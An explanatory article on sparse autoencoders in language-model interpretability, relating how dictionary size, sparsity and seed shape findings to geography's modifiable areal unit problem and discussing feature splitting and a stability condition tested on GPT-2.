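# How Findings from Sparse Dictionary Learning Depend on Scale and Granularity

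## Sparse dictionaries and the choices behind a finding

Sparse dictionary learning describes a signal as the sum of a few items from a large learned collection, the dictionary. It grew out of work in the 1990s on natural images and signal processing, and since 2023 it has become a common way to study large language models. Researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's internal activations from a few active units. Many of those units respond to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or misspelled words. Researchers hope that a catalogue of such units will give a readable account of what the model represents.

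An analyst training a sparse dictionary must choose how many units to learn, how many can be active at once, and which part of the model to read. Two careful analysts who choose differently can reach different findings about the same model.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list over a series of layers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. We can treat the list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry.

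Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at one token after the third layer is

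x = e + a₁ + p₁ + a₂ + p₂ + a₃ + p₃

where e is the vector the model first assigns to the token, a₁ is what the first attention block adds, p₁ is what the first MLP adds, and so on. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. An analyst who reads the stream at layer 3 therefore gets the output of three layers in one sum, with nothing to mark which layer contributed what.

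### Why single neurons are hard to read

Single neurons, the entries in the vector inside an MLP, are often hard to interpret, though they are the natural place to look for meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to such unrelated inputs polysemantic. There is even less reason to interpret single entries in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the axes of that space have no special standing.

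The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. A model with more features than dimensions cannot give each feature its own dimension, but it can give each one its own direction. For example, three features can share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the vector measures 1 along the first direction and −½ along the other two, so discarding negative values recovers the right answer. If two features are present at strength 1, each measures ½ instead of 1. If all three are, their vectors sum to zero and no feature can be recovered. Superposition therefore works only when most features are absent most of the time, which is what "sparse" means here. Because the features share dimensions, any single coordinate mixes several of them.

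Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress that superposition is a hypothesis nobody has established for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition.

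Some researchers also dispute that neurons are hopelessly mixed, a working assumption behind SAEs that may turn out to be only partly right. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples of mixed neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, propose judging a neuron by what it adds to the output as well as by what activates it.

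### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions from a large set. Then recovering the set is the old problem of sparse dictionary learning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) sets it up in those terms. An SAE attacks the problem with an encoder and a decoder. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, these are

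f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the activation vector, with n entries. W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, b is a vector of m offsets, and σ is a function that leaves no entry negative and turns most of them into zeros. The result, f, has m entries, usually many more than n. Each entry is the activation of one latent, the learned unit of an SAE, and latent i is active on x when fᵢ is above zero. D is a matrix with n rows and m columns, c is a vector of n offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The i-th column of D, written dᵢ, is the decoder direction of latent i, the vector that this latent adds to the reconstruction. Written out,

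x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and nearly all the terms are zero on any one input. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary size or width.

Training runs a large body of text through the language model, collects the activations at one place, and adjusts W, b, D and c to make the average of this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. S(f) is a penalty that grows as the description becomes less sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A higher λ makes descriptions sparser but reconstruction worse.

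Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents. The average of that number over inputs is the SAE's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. But almost any small change in f leaves the count unchanged, so it can't guide training that works by small adjustments. The original SAEs instead penalise the sum of the latent activations, which is called the L1 penalty. This penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that clearly belong in the description. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so trainers usually fix each decoder direction at length one.

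The main SAE variants differ in their activation function σ. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst chooses the sparsity directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

The loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. The dictionary that best lowers it may match the model's own features, but training does not check this. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the recovery of any particular underlying structure as a separate question.

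### From a latent to a label

A trained SAE has thousands of latents, which are numbered but not named. To name one, people look at the texts that activate it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two examples. A latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to represent mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to represent typing errors.

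A dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that first runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the latent fired and how strongly, and asks a second language model for a short description. Snippets such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back" lead to a label about movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scoring model then receives the label with new snippets and predicts which of them activate the latent. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score.

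The label also depends on which snippets the program shows. If it shows only those with the strongest activations, the label tends to be crisp but too narrow, and it fits the weaker cases badly. Snippets from the whole range of activation can produce a label so broad that it conveys little. Such choices can also change the scores, according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025). Kim and colleagues note that there is no known correct label to check against.

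### What the analyst chooses

Of these choices, dictionary size gets the most attention. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons, and Kim and colleagues put the typical range at 16,384 to 262,144 latents. A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, a pattern called feature splitting. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would yield canonical units, a unique and complete set of latents that cannot be divided further.

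The analyst also sets the sparsity, through λ or k, separately from the dictionary size. Two SAEs can both have 16,384 latents while one uses 30 of them per token and the other uses 150. With TopK, values of k between 32 and 150 are common, according to Barez and colleagues.

The random seed also affects which dictionary an SAE learns. It sets the starting values of the SAE's matrices, and training from different starting values can produce different dictionaries with nearly the same loss. Few people have a reason for choosing a particular seed, and they usually report results from only one. The training data matters too, because an SAE can learn a latent only for something that appears in its text often enough to be worth a place in the dictionary.

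The choice of layer and of site within it determines what the dictionary describes. The residual stream holds everything accumulated up to that point, while the output of one MLP holds only that MLP's contribution.

The last choices are how to pool activations and how to group latents. An SAE produces one list of latent activations per token, but people often want to describe whole documents, languages or groups of users, so they must combine many lists into one. Suppose a latent has activation 8 on one token of a 1,000-token document and 0 on the rest. Its maximum over the document is 8 and its mean is 0.008. An analyst who uses the maximum will conclude that the document contains the concept the latent represents, while one who uses the mean may miss it. Analysts also group latents, for example by summing the activations of all those whose labels mention law.

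Dictionary size, sparsity, layer and level of aggregation make up the resolution of an analysis. Seed and data can still change the result at a fixed resolution. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest treating interpretability methods as statistical estimators, whose findings carry uncertainty and need testing against explicit alternatives. On that view, an SAE finding is an estimate made under particular settings, and it is reasonable to check how much it changes under different ones.

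### Seven kinds of claim

The answer may differ between findings, because people use SAEs to support quite different claims. The following sections test seven kinds of claim.

1. A concept is represented. Some latent fires on Arabic script, so the model represents Arabic script.

2. A concept is absent. No latent fires on chess openings, so the model does not represent them. This asks much more of the dictionary than a claim of presence. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a failed search may be due to the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data or the encoder, and that an inactive latent does not show that the information is missing.

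3. A latent means X. Latent 3450 means "Arabic script". Bricken and colleagues separate two things that such a label promises. One is specificity: when the latent is active, Arabic script is usually there. The other is sensitivity: when Arabic script is there, the latent is usually active. A latent can have either without the other.

4. The model has N features of a kind. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling 540 language-specific units in the SAEs of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. It is a short step from there to saying that the model has 540 language-specific features, but the number counts latents.

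5. A feature arises at layer L. A latent for sarcasm shows up in the SAE for layer 12 and not in the one for layer 11, so the model works out sarcasm at layer 12. The claim compares two separately trained dictionaries, and it is about a stream in which earlier contributions persist.

6. A latent causes a behaviour. Turning up the Arabic latent makes the model write Arabic. To test this, an analyst changes the latent's activation from fᵢ to a new value gᵢ and passes x + (gᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ on to the rest of the model. Passing on an edited reconstruction instead would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

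7. Two models or two datasets differ. A new version of a model has a latent for flattery that the old version lacks, or customer complaints activate an "anger" latent more than product reviews do. The comparison of models needs some way of matching latents across dictionaries. The comparison of datasets can use a single dictionary, but it depends on how the analyst averages over tokens and texts.

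## The modifiable areal unit problem and how far it carries over

Geographers met a similar difficulty long before SAEs existed. A census office collects answers from individual people and publishes totals or averages for areas such as counties, whose borders could usually have been drawn elsewhere. Moving the borders can change statistical results even though the individual answers stay the same. This is the modifiable areal unit problem. According to Wong's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Openshaw and Taylor coined the term in 1979, though other researchers had noticed parts of the problem by 1934.

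The modifiable areal unit problem consists of a scale effect and a zoning effect. The scale effect is a change in results caused by dividing the data into fewer or more units, as when an analyst moves from neighbourhoods to counties. The zoning effect is a change caused by drawing different boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, gives the example of postal codes and legislative districts, which may be about equal in number within a region but have quite different borders. Both effects differ from the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of assuming that what holds for an area's average also holds for the people in it.

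### Six areas in three zones

A small example shows how strong a zoning effect can be. Six areas each have a value for two variables, x and y:

(1,2), (1,0), (1,4), (3,0), (3,4), (3,2)

Suppose six areas have (x, y) values of (1,0), (1,2), (1,4), (3,0), (3,2) and (3,4). The correlation between x and y is 0. If we merge the areas into three zones of two and average the values in each zone, the correlation depends on which areas we pair. Pairing them in the order listed gives zone means of (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and a correlation of +1. Pairing the second with the third, the first with the sixth and the fourth with the fifth gives (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), and a correlation of −1.

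Six areas can be paired in 15 ways. In seven of them, at least one variable has the same mean in every zone, so the correlation is undefined. The other eight give correlations of +1, ½, ½, 0, 0, −½, −½ and −1. These average 0, which is also the correlation across the original six areas. So in this example, moving from six units to three doesn't change the correlation on average, but it can be as low as −1 or as high as +1 depending on the pairing.

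This also suggests a way to tell the two effects apart in real data, which is to draw many different zonings at each number of zones. A shift in the average result as the number of zones changes is a scale effect, and the spread of results at a fixed number of zones is the zoning effect.

### What averaging removes

The variation in x splits into a part between zones and a part within them. Write xᵢⱼ for the value of area i in zone j, x̄ⱼ for the mean of zone j, nⱼ for the number of areas in that zone, and x̄ for the overall mean. Then

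Σⱼ Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄)² = Σⱼ nⱼ (x̄ⱼ − x̄)² + Σⱼ Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

The left side is the total variation. The first term on the right is the variation between zones, which averaging keeps. The second is the variation within zones, which averaging discards. The covariation of x and y splits in the same way, with each square replaced by the product of the corresponding deviations in x and y.

There is one important difference, which *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, points out. Variation within a zone is never negative, so merging areas can only reduce the variation in a variable. Covariation within a zone can have either sign, so merging can push the covariation up or down. In the six-area example the amounts are:

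| | Total | Between zones, paired in order | Within | Between zones, second pairing | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in x | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Variation in y | 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Covariation | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Both pairings discard a third of the variation in x and three quarters of the variation in y, and differ only in the covariation they remove. Pairing in order puts (1,4) and (3,0) in the same zone, where y falls as x rises. Averaging removes that decrease, and the zone means lie on a rising line. The second pairing averages (1,0) with (3,4), which removes an increase instead. An analyst who knows only how much variation was lost therefore cannot tell which way the correlation moved.

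On real maps, merging areas often makes correlations stronger. Averaging smooths out local differences, which reduces the spread in both variables. A correlation is the covariation divided by a measure of that spread, so a smaller spread tends to raise it. Wong gives an example from Washington, D.C., where 433 small census units called block groups were nested inside 188 larger ones called tracts. The correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents was 0.2800 across block groups and 0.3247 across tracts. Wong also notes that nothing changes when the merged areas have identical values, because averaging then loses no information.

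### The evidence from real maps

Gehlke and Biehl published the first demonstration of the problem in 1934. Manley (2006), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon*, reproduces their figures for juvenile delinquency and monthly rents. The correlation was −0.502 across 252 areas and grew stronger each time they merged areas, reaching −0.763 with 25 areas. Another of their series did not strengthen at every step. It started at −0.563, weakened, and then strengthened to −0.621. Correlations also changed when they aggregated random coin tosses, so the effect does not require a social process.

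Openshaw and Taylor's study of Iowa is the best-known work on the problem. They correlated the Republican share of the vote in 1968 with the share of elderly people across the state's 99 counties, which gave 0.3466. They then merged the counties into fewer zones in thousands of different ways and recalculated the correlation each time. To make a random map with six zones, for example, their program picked six counties as starting points, then repeatedly chose a zone at random and added a random unassigned neighbouring county until none were left. They also tried zones whose counties did not have to be adjacent.

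Openshaw and Taylor reported that correlations could range from −0.999 to 0.999 for many of the zone counts they tried. Even with 72 zones, which means merging only a few counties, they found correlations from −0.579 to 0.927.

A replication in 2026 used presidential votes and the population over 60, and got 0.22 for the 99 counties. It also added up votes and people before calculating each zone's percentages, where the original had averaged the county percentages. With 1,000 random maps at each number of zones, where the counties in a zone had to touch, the replication found:

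| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.363 | 0.990 | 0.590 | 0.218 |
| 12 | −0.184 | 0.842 | 0.451 | 0.169 |
| 24 | −0.015 | 0.732 | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| 48 | 0.044 | 0.501 | 0.285 | 0.077 |
| 78 | 0.106 | 0.363 | 0.240 | 0.045 |

Both effects are visible here. As the number of zones falls, the mean rises from 0.240 to 0.590 and the spread at a fixed number of zones gets much wider. The replication's write-up incorrectly describes the original as finding that the range narrows with fewer zones. The thesis chapter compared its own simulations with the original's distributions and describes both as growing wider and flatter. Part of the widening occurs because a correlation computed from six points is much noisier than one computed from 78.

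At 72 zones, the replication's random maps gave correlations between 0.103 and 0.409, far short of the extremes Openshaw and Taylor reported. A random sample of maps shows the typical result fairly well but can miss the results of unusual maps. In the replication, as in the original study and the six-area example, the amount of variation lost had no clear relationship with the resulting correlation.

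Grouping counties into fewer regions does not always raise the mean correlation. The thesis chapter used artificial data for the map of Iowa, with the same starting correlation of 0.3466 and a similar tendency for neighbouring counties to resemble each other. In one of the more extreme cases, the gap between the lowest and highest correlations was 0.34 with 45 regions and 1.66 with 10, out of a possible 2. The mean correlation fell to 0.22 with 10 regions, whereas it had risen in the replication.

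Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, examined how this problem affects regressions. They filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with three randomly drawn variables and merged the cells into square blocks of 4, 16, 25 or 100. They then shifted the blocks east or south, one cell at a time, to draw new borders at the same scale. Averages hardly changed. In the paper's online appendix, one version of the outcome variable has a mean of 0.506 both for single cells and for blocks of 100. Correlations started near zero and moved in both directions, varying more with larger blocks. In a version with unevenly distributed values, one variable had a significant negative association with the outcome across single cells but a significant positive one across most of the block maps.

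Lee and colleagues also checked how often changing the borders changed the result for that variable. The association was statistically significant on one map but not the other in 28 of 80 pairs when values were unevenly distributed, and in 8 of 80 pairs when they were evenly distributed. A tiny change in an estimate can move it across the significance threshold, so these counts probably overstate how often the association changed in substance, and the reversal of sign is more worrying.

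Their examples from real politics vary in strength. One reanalyses Colantone and Stanig's study of support for Brexit. Moving from smaller to larger statistical regions removed the significant link with import competition in some models, and made immigrant arrivals a significant negative predictor of support. This is a good test because other researchers had already used the larger regions to study the same question. Another example correlates population density with the Democratic vote across each state's congressional districts. The correlations range from nearly −1 in Idaho to nearly +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana, but Idaho has only two districts, and any two points that differ on both variables give a correlation of exactly +1 or −1.

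### What geographers do about it

Mennis writes that the problem has no solution because it arises whenever data are aggregated over space. Geographers and political scientists have several ways of dealing with it, but they do not all agree on what those methods should achieve.

Lee and colleagues put theory first. If an analyst can show that only one kind of unit makes sense for the question, results from other units are irrelevant. Their example is research on drug violence in Mexico. Some studies explain violence by whether the same party governs the municipality and the state. Party alignment of this kind is a property of a municipality, so municipalities are the right unit. A study that links violence to income inequality without proposing a mechanism has no such reason to choose municipalities, since inequality exists in any area with more than one household.

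When several units remain plausible, as they often do, Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with the alternatives. A single repeat is informative if the list of plausible units is short, but much less so if theory leaves the list open. Lee and colleagues also warn against using the smallest available unit by default, because that can add artificial variation and make errors in people's locations matter more. In five years of two leading political science journals, they found 112 papers that used areas with a plausible alternative, but only 14 that repeated their analysis with different areas.

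Wong describes a different response, which is to treat each result as one of many possible results and report the whole range. Another is to design zones for a purpose instead of using existing ones. *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data* puts the number of alternative maps at almost an infinity, even when the data and the drawing style are fixed. Britain designed its small census areas partly to make each one internally similar, for example in housing tenure.

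Mennis argues that a result that appears at one scale and vanishes at another is not necessarily invalid, because it may indicate the scale at which a process operates. Manley goes further and prefers to call the modifiable areal unit problem a phenomenon that provides information about how people and places are organised. This seems right where there is independent reason to expect a process at the scale where the result appears. Without such a reason, a real local process can look the same as an artefact of where the borders were drawn.

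### Latents as zones

None of these studies involved a neural network. Their results are published findings about areas and people, and extending them to SAEs is an analogy. The natural way to line up the terms is this:

| Geography | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| A person or small area | The activation vector at one token |
| A zone | A latent |
| The number of zones (scale) | Dictionary size |
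| Where the borders run (zoning) | Seed and sparsity, at a fixed dictionary size |

The two problems are mathematically the same in one extreme case, an SAE in which exactly one latent is active on each token, always with an activation of 1, and decoder directions can have any length. Each token then belongs to one latent, as each person belongs to one county. If the offset c is zero, the decoder direction that minimises the error for a latent is the mean of all the activation vectors assigned to it. The reconstruction error is then the variation within zones, and the total variation splits exactly as in the formula above. Training such an SAE means looking for the zoning with the least variation within zones, which statisticians call k-means clustering.

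Ordinary SAEs depart from this case in several ways, and each departure changes what the analogy can support.

**Latents overlap.** Mennis defines the geographical problem in terms of discrete, non-overlapping units that together cover a whole region. If m such units divide up a population, the average unit holds 1/m of the people. In an SAE, many latents are usually active on the same token, so the average latent's breadth, meaning the share of tokens on which it is active, depends on L0 as well as the number of latents. With m latents, the average breadth is L0/m, because the shares of all the latents add up to L0. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, raising L0 from 30 to 150 therefore increases the average breadth fivefold, from 0.18% of tokens to 0.92%.

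Sparsity therefore fits the zoning row awkwardly. It meets Openshaw and Taylor's definition because the number of units stays constant, but it also changes how much each unit covers, which geographers would normally call scale. An analyst who compares two dictionary sizes also needs to report how L0 changed, because if dictionary size and L0 both double, the average latent covers as much as before.

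Overlap also prevents variation from dividing cleanly into parts. In an ordinary SAE, the reconstruction error can be correlated with the reconstruction, so the variation in the two need not add up to the total. The L1 penalty makes this likely because it shrinks each latent's contribution and leaves part of it in the error.

**Latents are learned from the data.** County borders mostly predate the statistics compiled with them, but an SAE places its latents where they reduce the loss. This makes the latents more like Britain's designed census areas than like Openshaw and Taylor's random zones. It should rule out many bad groupings, so we have no reason to expect the enormous ranges from Iowa to carry over. Experiments on SAEs are needed to measure how far dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree.

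Learning the units from the data has its own risk, because grouping data by the variables under study can strengthen the correlation between them. In an older study, Blalock correlated the non-white share of the population with the gap between white and non-white incomes, and got 0.54 before merging any areas. Manley reports that when Blalock merged the areas into ten groups, the correlation was 0.26 with random grouping, 0.81 with neighbours grouped together, and 0.95 with areas grouped by the values of either variable. An SAE groups inputs by the activations that the analyst wants to study. A clean pattern across latents may therefore come partly from how training formed them.

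**Latents need not nest.** Every block group in Washington lies inside one tract, so an analyst can merge block groups into tracts and know exactly what changed. A larger SAE is usually trained from a new random initialization, and the standard loss does not require its latents to subdivide those of a smaller one. Comparing one small dictionary with one large dictionary therefore mixes a scale effect with a zoning effect. The Iowa simulations suggest training several dictionaries at each size to separate the two effects. A difference between sizes then counts as a scale effect only if it is large compared with the variation among dictionaries of the same size.

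**There is no agreed smallest unit.** Manley distinguishes modifiable units from non-modifiable ones, such as a person, whom nobody can subdivide. Every census map is based on people, and everyone agrees on what counts as one person. SAE analysts have something similar in one respect, the individual activation vectors. They have better access to these than most geographers have to individual census records, which a census office would keep confidential, and they can fit as many dictionaries to the vectors as their compute allows.

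But SAE researchers want to find the features that explain an activation vector, and there is no independent list of those. Yule and Kendall described a similar situation with farmland in 1950. A piece of ground cannot grow wheat and potatoes at the same time, so a correlation between the two crops exists only for areas large enough to contain both, and the analyst chooses how large. Their correlations across English data ran from 0.22 to 0.99 depending on that choice, and they concluded that each value held only for the units used to calculate it. Researchers who hoped for canonical units were in effect hoping that latents would be natural units, as people are. If latents are more like plots of farmland, an SAE finding needs to be reported with its dictionary size and sparsity, just as a correlation between crops needs to be reported with the size of the area.

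How far the problem carries over also depends on the kind of finding. Geographers have mostly studied correlations and regressions across zones, and in the grid simulations simple averages were stable but relationships between variables were not. Few SAE claims are about correlations across latents. Most are about whether a latent exists, what it means, what it does, or how many latents there are. The evidence from maps is a good reason to ask how each of these depends on the dictionary, but it doesn't show how they do. The number of latents depends on it most obviously, because the analyst sets the total in advance, much as people chose to divide Iowa into 99 counties.

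The advice to justify the unit by theory is the hardest to apply to dictionary learning. A political scientist can justify using electoral districts as the unit of analysis because votes are counted in them. Nobody has an equally good reason for preferring 16,384 latents to 65,536. The closest equivalent would be evidence about which directions the model's later layers use, and that has to come from experiments on the model.

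## Feature splitting and the number of features

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as text, using letters, digits and two symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and got readable ASCII text. All these dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the number of base64 latents depends on which dictionary an analyst examines.

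*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes feature splitting by treating each latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A broad latent has split when its set is roughly the union of several narrower sets that barely overlap. Bricken and colleagues also saw latents merge as dictionaries grew, so latents across dictionary sizes do not form a simple tree.

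The narrower latents can track real differences in what the model does. For example, the digit latent gives much less support to another digit as the next token, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. But a real difference need not be a separate feature. The model might represent base64 text once and mark letters and digits separately, and an SAE could still learn narrow latents that each combine base64 with one type of character. Hierarchies among features and multidimensional features can both cause this.

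### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose the model represents any dog with a direction u, and adds a direction v if the dog is a labrador, where u and v are perpendicular and have length one. The activation for a labrador is then u + v, which has length √2, about 1.41. An SAE with a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent reconstructs it with activations of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with a single latent pointing along u + v reconstructs it equally well with one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. By the triangle inequality, the single latent gives a lower L1 penalty whenever u and v point in different directions. A penalty on the number of active latents would also be lower with the single latent.

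Now add poodles, equally common, with their own perpendicular direction. Ignoring the small shrinkage that the penalty causes, three possible dictionaries compare as follows:

| Latents | Average squared error | Average L1 penalty, before weighting by λ |
|---|---|---|
| One for both breeds | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| One for each breed | 0 | 1.41 |
| "Dog", "labrador" and "poodle" | 0 | 2 |

The third dictionary matches how the model in this example works, but it has a higher loss than the second and uses an extra latent. An SAE with room for one latent learns something like "dog", but with room for two it learns the breeds instead of the general latent.

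### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, turns this into a general condition. Dorrell uses the standard loss with an L1 penalty, but drops the encoder and optimizes the latent activations for each input directly. Dorrell then examines when no small change to the activations and decoder directions can lower the loss.

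Let rⱼ be the activation of latent j divided by its average over all inputs, so that rⱼ is 0 when the latent is off. Let θᵢⱼ be the angle between the decoder directions of latents i and j. A stable dictionary must satisfy, for every latent i,

(1 − cos θᵢ₁, …, 1 − cos θᵢₘ) ∈ conv{(r₁, …, rₘ) : fᵢ = 0}

Here conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of some points. The points describe the whole dictionary's behavior on inputs where latent i is off. For just two latents, the condition requires 1 − cos θᵢⱼ to lie between the lowest and highest values that rⱼ takes while latent i is off.

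Suppose latent i represents "dog" and latent j represents "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is off whenever the dog latent is off, and rⱼ is always 0. The condition then requires 1 − cos θᵢⱼ = 0, so the pair is unstable unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction.

Tilting the labrador latent slightly towards "dog", so that it points along v + 0.1u, allows the dog latent's activation on labradors to fall from 1 to 0.9 without changing the reconstruction. The total activation then falls from 2 to about 1.905. Further tilting keeps lowering the total until the dog latent no longer fires on labradors, which is absorption. If the labrador latent sometimes fired without the dog latent, tilting would make the reconstruction worse, because it would add some "dog" to inputs that have none and the dog latent's activation could not go negative to cancel it.

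Latents that vary independently satisfy the condition easily. Mutually exclusive categories with perpendicular directions also satisfy it easily, provided that some inputs belong to none of them. Splitting "dog" into breeds produces such categories, and Dorrell treats absorption as the same kind of split, with a leftover category for dogs of no listed breed.

Zhang and colleagues show that such a division is not always possible. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several latents all fire is convex and can't have a hole. If labradors are in the middle of the other dogs in activation space, no such region can contain all the other dogs without also containing the labradors.

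Feature splitting is not evidence that the model lacks a general feature. The loss is lower for a dictionary without a "dog" latent even when the model has a "dog" direction and uses it.

### Where splitting stops

A larger dictionary allows more of these reductions in the penalty. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on one input, a new latent aligned with that input could replace both and lower the penalty. If the supply of latents is unlimited, repeating this replacement leaves only one latent active on each input. Inputs can then share a latent only if they lie on the same ray from the decoder offset c.

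We can also test whether a new latent would help. Suppose the error on some input has length e, and the sparsity penalty has weight λ. A new latent that points along the error, with a small activation a, changes that input's loss from e² to (e − a)² + λa. This lowers the loss only if e > λ/2. So once a dictionary is stable and every input's error is at most λ/2, adding latents cannot lower the loss. Dorrell proves that if a locally optimal dictionary passes this test, no dictionary of any size has a lower loss. Dorrell writes the penalty weight as 2λ, which makes the bound λ.

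Splitting can therefore end early when the data are simple. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents ever fired, one per arm. But in running text, the activations of two tokens in different contexts will almost never lie on exactly the same ray, so the theoretical limit is close to one latent per token of training data. Under this loss, an unlimited dictionary would return something closer to a list of the training examples than to the model's true features, contrary to a conjecture by Bricken and colleagues.

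A low loss is weak evidence that the latents mean anything. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes, as an extreme case, data on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower loss than the best possible pair of latents.

### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On about 65,000 tokens of web text like that used in training, 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. They form nearly 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the two-latent condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

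To show that the test can fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to layers it was not trained on:

| Layer | Share of variance the SAE misses | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

All the violations were strict hierarchies, in which one latent never fired without the other. Most had little to do with meaning. Of the 22 violations at layer 6, 18 involved the same broad latent, which fires only near the start of a text, on all of the first 40 tokens at layer 6 and on some of them at layer 8. At layer 6, any other latent that fires only on those tokens therefore never fires without it.

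Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". In the original web text, latents for grammatical words like "as" fire mostly when the foreign-word latent is off. On French Wikipedia, the foreign-word latent fires so widely that one of these grammatical latents never fires without it.

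These results fit the theory, but the two-latent test is easy to pass because it uses the highest activation a latent reaches while the other is off. A single token can be enough, so a "labrador" latent that fired once without "dog" could pass. Dorrell also tested groups of up to 100 latents and found no violations on the web text, though the search was not exhaustive. Roughly two thirds of the SAE's latents fired too rarely for even this wider test. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a stable dictionary.

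*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss when latents with similar directions activate together. It reports less feature splitting without worse reconstruction, which supports the view that splitting comes partly from the training objective.

### Features with more than one dimension

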